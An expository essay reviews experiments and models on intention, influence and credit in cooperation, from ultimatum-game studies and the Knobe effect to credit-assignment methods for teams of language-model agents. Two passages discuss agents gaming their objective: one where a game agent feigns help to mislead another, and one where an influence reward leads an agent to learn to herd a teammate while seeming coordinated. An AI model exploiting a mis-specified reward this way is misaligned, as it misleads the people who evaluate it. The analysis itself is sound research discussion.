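In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave proposers a limited choice of offers. Responders rejected the same offer, 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves, at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A theory based only on outcomes can't explain this, because the responder chooses between the same two outcomes each time.

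Rabin's formula gives a reason for the difference. Suppose the responder will accept. If the proposer's only other option is an even split, the responder's equitable payoff is 3.5 and the kindness of the 8/2 offer is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −1/2. If the only other option is to keep all 10, the equitable payoff is 1 and the kindness of the same offer is (2 − 1)/2 = +1/2. If there is no other option, the kindness is 0.

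The formula can't explain finer differences. When two efficient options give the responder different amounts, the one that gives more always scores +1/2 and the other −1/2, however large the difference. The 8/2 offer therefore scores −1/2 whether the alternative is an equal split or one that leaves the proposer with 2 and the responder with 8, although refusing to give away most of the money seems easier to excuse than refusing to share it equally.

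For rewards, the natural comparison is between trust given by choice and trust that was forced. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, made this comparison to distinguish theories based on the intentions people attribute to one another from theories based only on outcomes. An outcome-based theory predicts the same repayment whether the trust was chosen or forced.

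In *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) ran a similar comparison for help and harm together. Players A and B started with 12 points each. A could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then transfer points to reward A, or spend points to punish A, with each point spent removing 3 from A. Each B stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move by A.

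In one condition, A chose its own move. In the other, an experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine A's move. The researchers matched the probabilities of the dice to choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. They showed B these probabilities in both conditions so that B would have the same expectations about A's move. The table shows how much B's response changed A's payoff.

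| A's move | Average, A chose | Average, dice | Median, A chose | Median, dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 | −9 | 0 |
| Took 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 | −6 | 0 |
| Did nothing | −0.88 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Gave 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 | +4 | 0 |
| Gave 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 | +9 | 0 |

Each extra point that A gave increased B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the amount, and by 0.3 points when dice determined it. None of the 33 Bs in the first condition was entirely selfish, compared with 30% of the 23 in the second.

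Outcomes still mattered. When dice determined A's move, 39% of Bs rewarded or punished A in a consistent way, although A had done nothing to deserve it. The average response also rose with the size of the gift, but this trend was only weakly significant. The results therefore best fit theories that combine outcomes and intentions, such as the one in Falk and Fischbacher's *A theory of reciprocity* (2006).

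According to Falk and colleagues, four earlier studies, by Charness, by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, by Offerman, and by Cox, found little or no evidence that intentions affect how much people reward others. They suggest two main reasons. In three of the four studies, rewarding the first mover greatly increased the total payoff, so people may have done it for efficiency, whatever they thought of the first mover. In three of the four, the first mover could choose how kind to be but could not hurt the second mover, so its choice may not have seemed significant.

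Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. But they changed several features at once, so the comparison with earlier studies doesn't show which feature mattered. If people need to see that the other person could have hurt them, intention may have little effect on everyday help, where harm was never a realistic option.

Cox (2004) also questioned whether earlier experiments supported common conclusions about trust and reciprocity. In the investment game, a second mover may return money out of gratitude, or because they have $37 and the other player has $1. Separating these motives requires a control in which someone divides the same money without having received a favor.

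These experiments all measure how the recipients respond. They show that people treat a declined alternative as evidence of intention, but not that people are right to do so.

### Generosity that pays

The data from the dice experiment show how the inference can go wrong. An A who takes 6 points has 18, but B's average punishment brings this down to 9.91. An A who gives 6 has 6 left, but B's average reward brings this up to 12.55. Doing nothing yields 11.12. A selfish A who predicted these responses would therefore give points. If B responded to A's choices as B did to the dice rolls, taking 6 would yield 16.57 and giving 6 would yield 7.39, so the same selfish A would take as much as possible.

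Giving looks like passing up a selfish option only if we ignore what B will do next. Rabin makes the same point about ultimatum games, where a proposer may offer a fair split because it prefers fairness or because it expects the responder to reject an unfair one.

To distinguish these motives, we need to know what the first mover believed. In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) asked players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game what they expected the other player to do, and what they thought the other player expected of them. About 80% of first movers made the choice that was best for their own payoff, best according to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, or both. The rest were almost always kinder than the theory predicted. When a choice was best in both ways, we can't tell which motive produced it, even if we know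 the player's beliefs.

If A gives B 6 points to earn a reward, A still intends B to receive them, as a means in Bentham's sense. Evidence of sacrifice instead helps show whether A valued B's gain for its own sake or only for what it would bring A.

### Comparison with a self-interested actor

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) applies the economists' kind of comparison to the games used in multi-agent learning. It defines cooperation by contrast with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation. The measure accounts for the other agents' behavior and applies within a chosen horizon in time and space.

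Computing the measure requires solving only a single-agent Markov decision process, a model in which one agent chooses actions step by step and the environment responds. If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, they become part of that environment, so finding the best selfish plan is an ordinary planning problem. Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to a range of behaviors in social dilemmas and predator-prey games, and they present it as a way for developers to establish whether a system behaves cooperatively.

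Difference rewards often lack a sensible default action. This measure always has one, which is what the agent would do if it cared only about itself.

The choice of horizon can greatly change the answer. Suppose A gives B 6 points in the dice experiment's game, so that B has 30. A self-interested actor that ignored B's response would have taken 6 points and left B with 6, which is 24 fewer. One that looked one move further ahead, and knew the average responses, would have given either 4 or 6 points, since both leave it with almost the same number of points on average. B would then have had 24 or 30 points, so the difference falls to 6 or 0. A longer horizon better excludes generosity that is really an investment. But if the horizon is long enough, and others return favors reliably enough, almost any help may be what a self-interested actor would have done.

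### When interests coincide

In a pure team game, all players receive the same reward, so a player can help a teammate without giving up any reward. Everyone ranks the payoffs the same way, and only the best one is Pareto-efficient. By Rabin's formula, a player's kindness is therefore at most 0, and it is negative if the player does less than the best for the team.

P1's penalty for extra walking makes the key-and-lock game slightly different from a pure team game, but the result is the same. The table compares the original game with a version in which P1 gets 10 for its own arrival, whatever happens to P2. The contrast is P2's expected payoff minus what it would have been with a self-interested P1, a simple measure in the spirit of Barnett and colleagues' definition. In the late case, P1 still gives P2 a 50% chance of being able to use the lock, and the contrast is based on P2's actual prospects.

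| Case | Kindness, shared reward | Contrast, shared reward | Kindness, own reward | Contrast, own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | +5 |
| On the way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Blocking | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 or −2 |

When P1 has its own reward, the detour lowers its payoff from 10 to 9 and raises P2's expected payoff from 4 to 9. The kindness function and the contrast both give credit for this detour but not for help on the way, whereas peakedness scores the two cases the same. In the late case, the kindness function gives credit because it is based on what P1 expected, while the contrast gives none, because P2 gained nothing. The entry for blocking is uncertain because a P1 that cares only about its own arrival has no reason to prefer open exits to closed ones.

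With the shared reward, a self-interested P1 would also take the detour, so the choice can't show whether P1 cares about P2's success or only about the reward that comes with it. This is a serious limit when judging agents like those in the foraging game, where no agent can earn anything without all the others.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rule does better here than one might expect. If P2 ignores the lock, P1 loses 1 for nothing by taking the detour, so going straight isn't always worse. Going straight therefore counts toward the equitable payoff, (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, and the detour is kind because it gives P2 more than that, an expected 9. In the on-the-way case, walking around the key is never better for either player, so it doesn't count, and stepping on the key is neutral.

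The single-effect intention test gives the same answers. P1 lost nothing overall by making the detour, but it risked ending up worse off if P2 didn't use the lock. In a team game, taking that kind of risk can be evidence that P1 was counting on its teammate, though it can't show that P1 was unselfish.

An experimenter could look for unselfishness by separating the players' rewards, as in the right-hand half of the table. This works well with people, because they keep their values when the payoffs change. But a trained agent's policy was shaped by its reward, so if we retrain P1 on its own reward alone, we are testing a different agent. If we put the original P1 into the new game without retraining, it will probably keep making the detour out of habit, and an observer would see it pass up a point for P2's benefit.

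## How do people weigh intention against influence when they judge who helped?

The experiments on reciprocity recorded how people respond when someone helps or harms them. Psychologists have also studied how onlookers, who have nothing to gain from their answers, judge one agent's effect on another. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) asked 450 people to judge short animations of such interactions. They also built a model of these judgements that calculates intention and influence separately and then combines them.

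The game resembles the key-and-lock example. A red agent has to reach a star on a grid before time runs out, and some cells contain boxes that red can't move. A blue agent, which wants either to help or to hinder red, can move one box, once. The two agents take turns. Unlike P1, blue has no target of its own to move toward.

### Working back from a move to a goal

The model uses inverse planning to infer what blue wants. It starts from blue's actions and finds which goal would have made them sensible, whereas an ordinary planner starts from a goal and finds the best actions.

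Blue's reward is red's reward multiplied by a number $\chi$, minus the cost of blue's own moves. A helper has $\chi = 1$ and a hinderer has $\chi = -1$. For each of these goals, the planner calculates $Q(s, a, \chi)$, the total reward that blue can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The model assumes that blue usually picks good actions but sometimes slips:

$$p(a \mid s, \chi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a, \chi)\big)$$

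The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably blue picks the best action. Bayes' rule then turns this around, and the model repeats the step after each of blue's moves, starting from even odds:

$$p(\chi \mid s, a) \propto p(a \mid s, \chi)\, p(\chi)$$

In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a helpful P1 was 18 times as likely to step onto a key off its route as a P1 that cares only about its own walk. An observer who starts at even odds and sees this step should be about 95% (18/19) sure that P1 is a helper. If the key is on the route, the observer should stay at 50%.

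*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) had already tested inverse planning on social goals. Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios in which a large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. Each video stopped at four points, and viewers chose whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. The inverse planning model's answers correlated with the viewers' at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model that used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes of distance, reached only 0.67 and 0.66, although it did slightly better on the flower and the tree. It could detect that the large agent had a social goal but often confused helping with hindering.

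In one scenario, the small agent is about to enter the room with the flower when the large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step towards the flower, and then heads off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the planner, it was not strong evidence, because the small agent was nearly there and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People may therefore be quick to see an intention in a useful push from a passer-by, as in the on-the-way case. Such differences between the viewers and the planner arose early in the videos, though, and after the full videos their favored goals matched in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

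How much a move reveals about intention also depends on the game. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, used Bayes' rule to infer whether a player was planning for the pair or only for itself. They point out that two players who both reach their goals in a coordination game may just be lucky. In a social dilemma, where each could gain by competing, the same joint success is consistent only with an intention to cooperate.

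### What would have happened without blue?

To measure influence, Wu and colleagues' model removes blue from the game and simulates red playing alone 1,000 times for each animation, with some randomness in red's choices. At each step, the simulated red has a 0.1 probability of repeating what red actually did, and once it leaves that path, it plans its own moves. Blue's influence is the share of runs that end differently from the real game.

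This measure compares blue's presence with its absence, as the ordinary Shapley value does, and uses the final result instead of red's policy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people might compare blue with something else, such as a reasonable person in its place, and that nobody knows how people choose the comparison. The measure also misses cases where blue changes how red reaches the star but not whether it does. A measure based on policies could detect those cases.

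Even young children seem to make such comparisons. In an experiment from Bridgers, Yang and Gerstenberg's *Whom will Granny thank?*, two agents each caught a falling apple, one above a trash can and the other above a fruit basket. Preschoolers chose to thank the one above the trash can, whose apple would otherwise have been lost. When the agents caught crushed cans instead, the children thanked the one above the fruit basket.

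### Combining the two

Wu and colleagues propose that people add the two judgements together:

$$\text{Responsibility} = \alpha + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Intention} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Counterfactual}$$

Both inputs run from 0 to 100. *Intention* is how sure people are that blue wanted the result that occurred, so after a failure it measures how sure they are that blue meant to hinder. *Counterfactual* is how sure they are that the result would have been different without blue.

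In Experiment 1, 200 participants watched 30 animations. Each group of 50 answered a different question: what blue was trying to do, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was for the result. The model's simulations correlated with the counterfactual answers at 0.97, and its inferences correlated with the intention answers at 0.93. Wu and colleagues had tuned the model's randomness to these same answers, so it might not predict new answers as well.

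The formula for the responsibility ratings takes the other groups' average answers as inputs. The table compares it with versions that omit or replace a part. The heuristic model uses only what a viewer can see directly: the result, the number of steps each agent took, and how far the boxes moved.

| What the model uses | Correlation with responsibility | Typical error (points out of 100) | Participants it fitted best |
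|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 11.8 | 30 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 14.4 | 13 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | 21.8 | 3 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 23.6 | 1 |
| Heuristic | 0.65 | 24.6 | 3 |

Intention explains most of how people judge who helped, and including influence improves the fit to their judgments. Effort is a poor replacement for intention because the blue agent can work equally hard to help or to hinder.

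Several of the animations separate intention from influence:

- In two of them, blue seemed equally intent on helping and made a similar effort, but in one red would have reached the star anyway. Participants held blue less responsible for that success.
- In another, red succeeded although blue had tried to hinder it, and participants gave blue little responsibility for the success.
- Blue blocked red's way in two more. Participants held it less responsible for the failure when red would have failed without it.
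- In one, blue tried to help but made little difference and red failed. Participants did not hold blue very responsible.

Influence therefore matters to people even when they are sure of the intention. But the participants rated responsibility, and nobody asked them whether blue had helped. A person might well say that blue helped a little but was hardly responsible for the success.

### Influence through signals

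In Experiment 2, red watches blue, infers what blue wants and plans accordingly, for example by waiting for blue to clear a path. Blue's reward now also depends on what red believes about it, so blue can aim to look helpful while trying to hinder red. In one animation, blue goes to a box and picks it up as if to move it aside. Red heads that way, but blue leaves the box where it is, so red has to turn back and runs out of time.

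Blue has changed red's expectations but nothing on the grid. Participants recognized the trick, and one described it as luring red into a false sense that help was coming. If the trick made red surer of its route, blue would receive positive credit for it under the peakedness measure.

Signals can also leave people unsure whom to hold responsible. In *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, an earlier version of this work, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg asked some participants to explain in their own words why red had succeeded or failed. They compared two animations in which red failed and blue never moved a box. Many participants mentioned blue's deception in the first, while most faulted red in the second for doubting its own route.

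The new experiment had 150 participants and 24 animations. The combined formula again fitted the average responsibility ratings best, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the counterfactual answers alone and 0.83 for the intention answers alone. But it was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. The counterfactual answers alone were best for 20 or 21 of them, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right, and the intention answers alone were best for the rest. A formula that weighs both may therefore describe the average of people who attend to different things, although 24 answers per person is limited evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about both the counterfactual and intention questions in this experiment, and so differed in which they relied on.

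### The late and on-the-way cases

The fitted weight on intention is 0.69 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, while the weight on the counterfactual rises from 0.25 to 0.55. The three cases below show what this means for P1 when P2 reaches the target. If P1 opened the lock in time, the counterfactual is about 56, because P2 would have failed in five of the nine settings where it succeeds if the lock had stayed closed. In the late case, the counterfactual is 0. The table takes its intention values, 95% and 50%, from the inverse-planning example.

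| Case | Intention | Counterfactual | Responsibility, Experiment 1 weights | Responsibility, Experiment 2 weights | Credit by peakedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 95 | 56 | 82 | 72 | 1.06 |
| On the way | 50 | 56 | 51 | 55 | 1.06 |
| Late | 95 | 0 | 68 | 41 | 1.06 |

With either set of weights, P1 is most responsible in the detour case, but the two sets differ on whether a useful step on the way counts for more than a wasted detour. The weights probably depend on which animations the researchers chose, so they don't show how much intention counts relative to influence in general.

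The on-the-way figures are especially uncertain. Wu and colleagues list every combination of intention, result and counterfactual that they used, and blue never makes a difference that it didn't intend. Whenever blue's intention was unclear or went against the result, red would have fared the same without blue. The formula's value for unintended but decisive help is therefore an extrapolation.

If P2 fails in the late case, Selmonaj and colleagues hold that P1 still deserves credit for trying. The experiments can't confirm this, because participants rated blue's responsibility for the result that occurred. When blue tries to help and red fails, a low rating means that people don't blame blue, but it doesn't show whether they give blue credit for the attempt.

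### When the recipient ignores the help

Experiment 3 had 100 participants and looked at red's share of responsibility. The same two agents met twice in the same layout, and red always failed in the second round. In six pairs of rounds, blue cleared a path both times, but red used it only the first time and tried another route the second time. In the other six pairs, blue blocked red in the same way both times. Half the participants saw both rounds, and the other half saw only the second.

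| Average responsibility for the second failure | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw both rounds | 72.7 | 49.9 |
| Participants who saw only the second round | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| Blue was helping | 75.7 | 29.5 |
| Blue was hindering | 42.0 | 79.7 |

To explain red's ratings, Wu and colleagues simulated what would have happened if red had started with different beliefs about blue, rather than if blue had been removed. The results correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.98 for the formula for blue.

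In the helping rounds, as in the late case, one agent opens a path and the other goes a different way. Participants put most of the responsibility on the agent that ignored the path, and even more when they knew it had used the path before. P2 has a better excuse than red because P2 had already chosen when the lock opened, but an ICV doesn't capture this difference.

One result counts against treating onlookers as reliable judges of intention. When blue was hindering, people who saw it block red twice had more evidence of what it wanted than people who saw it do so once, but they were more divided about it. Wu and colleagues call this puzzling and don't explain it.

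### Harmful and helpful side effects

Blue always acts for the sake of its effect on red. To find out how people judge effects that an agent foresees but doesn't care about, the philosopher Joshua Knobe surveyed 78 people in 2003. He described a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits. The chairman knows the plan will also harm the environment, but says he doesn't care about that and only wants the profit. Of the people asked about this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the plan helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

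Neither effect is intended under the intention test, because the chairman would approve the plan for the profit whatever happened to the environment. Bentham would call both effects obliquely intentional. People answer differently in the two cases, although the chairman's attitude seems to be the same in both.

The finding, known as the Knobe effect or side-effect effect, has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful replications from 2018. One of them, Many Labs 2, found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two versions, compared with 1.45 in the original study. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the survey with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a sharper contrast than most earlier studies. They also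 asked participants to rate how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 1 to 6.

| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Called the effect intentional | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Average blame or praise | 5.18 | 2.44 |
| – among those who called it intentional | 5.34 | 3.90 |
| – among those who did not | 3.70 | 2.32 |

People who called the effect intentional gave more blame or praise. But among people who gave the same answer about intention, blame still exceeded praise by about 1.4 points, so judgements of intention account for only part of the gap.

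The Knobe effect isn't equally strong everywhere. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), failed to reproduce it with varied scenarios. In Germany, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found a stronger effect among managers and a weaker one among first-generation immigrants and members of religious communities. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they treat these differences as hypotheses for later studies.

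Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe argues that moral judgement is part of how people use the concept of intentional action. In a later version of this account, developed with Dean Pettit, he proposes that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect. People expect an agent to have some reluctance to harm the environment and some desire to help it, so an indifferent agent seems too willing when the effect is harmful and not willing enough when it is helpful.

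Others, such as Adams and Steadman, suggest that respondents attribute further attitudes to the chairman, and that these explain their answers. If so, respondents don't think the two chairmen have the same state of mind. Alicke and Nadelhoffer regard the answers as a mistake, but McCann disagrees. The wording may also matter, because helping and harming are different kinds of act, and replacing one with the other may change more than whether the effect is good or bad.

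### Can onlookers' judgements serve as a standard?

The Knobe effect makes it difficult to test a measure such as the ICV against people's judgments of the same games. Suppose P1 is rewarded only for its own arrival and takes its shortest route, knowing that a cell on that route will open the lock. In a second game, P1 knows that the cell will close P2's exits and takes the same route with the same indifference. If people judge P1 as they judge the chairman, most will say that P1 intentionally trapped P2 in the second game but did not intentionally let P2 through in the first.

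This agrees with the single-effect intention test for help but not for harm. A measure that fitted both kinds of judgement would have to consider whether the effect was good or bad, as well as what the agent was trying to do. That may suit a measure of responsibility, but it makes a poor standard for intention.

Even without the asymmetry, judgements like these show how people attribute intentions, and those attributions can be wrong. The box game has a right answer because the researchers decided what blue wanted. Nobody gives a trained agent a goal in this way, and its policy may not contain anything like the planner that an observer imagines. People will still see intentions in its behaviour. Ullman and colleagues note that adults who watch a short film of moving geometric shapes spontaneously attribute goals and intentions to them.

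## How is credit for cooperation used to train, evaluate and investigate groups of agents?

Engineers calculate credit to train a group of agents, to find out how well the group works together, or to establish who was responsible when something went wrong. Whether they need to know what an agent intended depends on which of these they are doing.

### Comparing an action with the agent's usual choice

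Training has to make each agent more likely to repeat the actions that helped. Difference rewards can do this, but they need a sensible action for comparison. *COSAC* traces one solution to Wolpert and Tumer (2001), who used the agent's own habits as the comparison. Their "aristocrat utility" for agent $k$ is

$$U_k = R(a_{-k}, a_k) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_k \sim \pi_k}\big[R(a_{-k}, a'_k)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward and $a_{-k}$ is the other agents' actions. The second term is the team's expected reward if agent $k$ redrew its action from its own policy while the other agents' actions stayed the same. This term doesn't depend on the action agent $k$ took, so subtracting it doesn't change which action looks best, but does remove much of the noise from teammates' good and bad choices.

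In the late case, P2 has already chosen to go down. With that choice held fixed, opening the lock doesn't change the reward, so P1 gets a credit of 0, compared with 1.06 bits under peakedness.

A later method, COMA (2018), trains a central critic to estimate the effect of changing one agent's action. The critic has to represent values for every combination of actions, and ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations. That is impractical for language models, whose actions are whole passages of text.

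### Three methods for teams of language models

The method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, CCPO for short, does without a critic. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and answers a mathematics problem. To measure the Thinker's credit, CCPO also has the Solver answer from the problem alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{together}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

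The Thinker gets positive credit if its reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, negative credit if it did the opposite, and zero if the Solver would have done equally well without it. The Solver's credit can't be calculated by removing the Solver, because then there would be no answer. Its reward instead combines its results with the Thinker and its results alone.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of problems after training with a shared reward and with CCPO.

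| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

These results are modest evidence that individual credit helps. The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, and the results on AMC23 include both large gains and a large loss. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation to grade the Solver's separate answers.

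*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the subtraction to larger teams in a method called SHARP. A planner breaks a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau^{\setminus m}$ be the same record with worker $m$'s part masked out. The credits are

$$\text{worker } m:\; c_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}), \qquad \text{planner}:\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \max(c_m, 0),$$

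where $M$ is the set of workers and $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose that four workers contributed to a right answer that would have been wrong without one of them. That worker gets 1, the others get 0, and the planner gets $\lambda/4$. If the answer is wrong, no worker can have positive credit, so the planner gets 0. This part of the reward never penalizes a planner for calling a worker that spoiled the answer. SHARP adds two other rewards, one that every agent gets for a right answer and one for using tools correctly.

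With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for the best competing method, which gave all agents the same reward for the outcome. On one set, the score was 47.00 with no individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both.

SHARP also raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the share with negative credit from 5.48% to 4.40%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since SHARP trains on the same credit that defines these categories. More than 80% of calls still had a credit of 0, though a call with 0 credit can still be useful. If two workers find the same fact, masking out either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get 0. The full Shapley value would give both some credit, but SHARP uses only the comparison in which the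 agent joins last.

For teams that act in a fixed order, *COSAC* models the team's reward as a sum with one term for each agent's action, $\varphi_1(a_1) + \dots + \varphi_K(a_K)$, and fits these terms to recorded results. Agent $k$'s credit then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_k(a'_k)\big]}_{\text{its own contribution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_j \mid a_1,\dots,a_k\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_j \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}\big]\Big)}_{\text{its effect on later agents}}$$

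The second part compares the later agents' expected contribution, given what agent $k$ did, with their average contribution over its possible actions. Like an ICV, it counts the effect on agents that have yet to move. But here the agents actually move in that order, and a change in a later agent's choice counts only as far as it affects the reward.

In one test, four models wrote a program together as planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer, and only the final program received a score. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared reward. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of it. Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 comparisons, so COSAC may help teams learn faster without improving their final performance.

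A sum of separate terms can miss the cases where cooperation matters. *COSAC* includes a game in which two agents score +1 if both choose even numbers or both choose odd ones, and −1 otherwise, so neither choice has any value by itself. The agents learned more slowly with credit based on the simple sum than with a shared reward. They learned fastest when the credit included a term for each pair of choices.

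These three methods credit agents for their effect on reward and make no claim about intention. Training doesn't require one, because it only matters whether the influence was good or bad for the team. If P1 steps on the key by accident and the open lock helps the team, P1's designer wants it to do that again. Help given on the way is as worth reinforcing as help that required a detour.

### Influence multiplied by its worth

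Rewarding influence alone ignores that difference. Suppose P1 heads for the key, P2 goes left expecting the lock to open, and P1 then turns away. P1 has strongly influenced P2, so it could receive a reward like the one Jaques and colleagues used, even though it sent P2 to a locked door.

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, correct this in a method for self-driving cars that merge onto a highway among human drivers. Car $k$'s reward for its contribution is

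$$r_k = \sum_{j \neq k} p_{kj} \cdot \underbrace{\log \frac{P(a_j \mid a_k)}{\bar P(a_j)}}_{\text{influence}} \cdot \underbrace{\Big(Q(a_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(a'_j)\big]\Big)}_{\text{worth}}$$

The influence term compares the probability of car $j$'s next action, given what car $k$ did, with the average probability of that action over everything car $k$ could have done. The worth term compares the value to the team of car $j$'s action with that of its usual choices in the same situation. The weight $p_{kj}$ is the model's confidence that $k$ influences $j$. It matters because two cars may brake together when traffic slows ahead, without either influencing the other.

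Multiplying the two terms gives the reward its sign:

| Car $k$ made car $j$'s action | Better than $j$'s usual choice | Worse than $j$'s usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| more likely | reward | penalty |
| less likely | penalty | reward |

P1 would now be penalized for luring P2 to the locked door, because P2 had better moves available. P1 can also be rewarded for discouraging a bad move, even if P2 still makes it.

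The correction is incomplete, though, because the worth term compares P2's action only with the other actions P2 has *after* P1 moves. In the blocking case, P1 closes P2's exits and P2 takes the one remaining route, which is poor but better than walking into a wall. P1 earns a small reward for trapping P2 because it made P2 more likely to take its best remaining move. CARGO adds this reward to the ordinary reward for driving well, and the ordinary reward would have to discourage P1 from blocking.

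Teng and colleagues report that, in dense simulated traffic, their system's success rate was 66% higher and its crash rate 56% lower than the best rival's on each measure. The system also includes safety limits on how the cars' policies may change, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the contribution reward.

### What would an agent learn if it were rewarded for peakedness?

A designer who has no reward function might want to train agents on peakedness instead.

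P1 gets 1.06 bits of credit for either opening the lock or closing the exits, so it would learn whichever was easier. If reaching the key takes several steps but blocking a corridor takes only one, P1 will probably learn to block corridors.

It could also earn the reward repeatedly. Suppose P1 corners P2, and P2 then escapes to open ground and is undecided again. P2's own move caused the loss of certainty, so P1 isn't penalized. P1 can then follow P2 and corner it again for another 1.06 bits. Doing this every five steps of a 50-step game would earn P1 10.6 bits, ten times as much as opening the lock once and letting P2 go. An observer who had only the peakedness scores might think a team trained this way was well coordinated, even if one member spent the whole game herding another.

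Finding out what P1 intended wouldn't solve this problem, because P1 would be acting for the sake of P2's certainty and so would intend its effect on P2 in the strict sense. The designer's mistake was to choose an effect that isn't worth having for its own sake.

### Can a team score well without cooperating?

People who evaluate teams often use total reward to measure cooperation. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested how well this works. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. In one layout, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass things to each other. In the other, each cook can make soup alone, although passing onions across the counter is quicker.

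To measure how much the cooks relied on each other, they described each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and by the facts it makes true. Two actions by different agents form an *interdependence* if the first makes true something that the second requires:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further conditions:

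- The object ends up as part of the goal. The onion has to end up in a finished soup.
- The object doesn't go in a circle. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already had it in that state.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents designed to work with unfamiliar partners. The table shows the average results with human partners.

| Agent | Cooperation optional: reward | Cooperation optional: constructive interdependences | Cooperation required: reward | Cooperation required: constructive interdependences |
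|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

COLE's teams earned more when cooperation was optional than when it was required, with only a sixth as many constructive interdependences. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 when cooperation was required and 0.19 when it was optional. The first figure is high partly because the cooks in that layout can't serve a soup without passing ingredients. When the agents played with copies of themselves in the optional layout, COLE and HSP earned the same reward, 120, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and HSP only 1.82.

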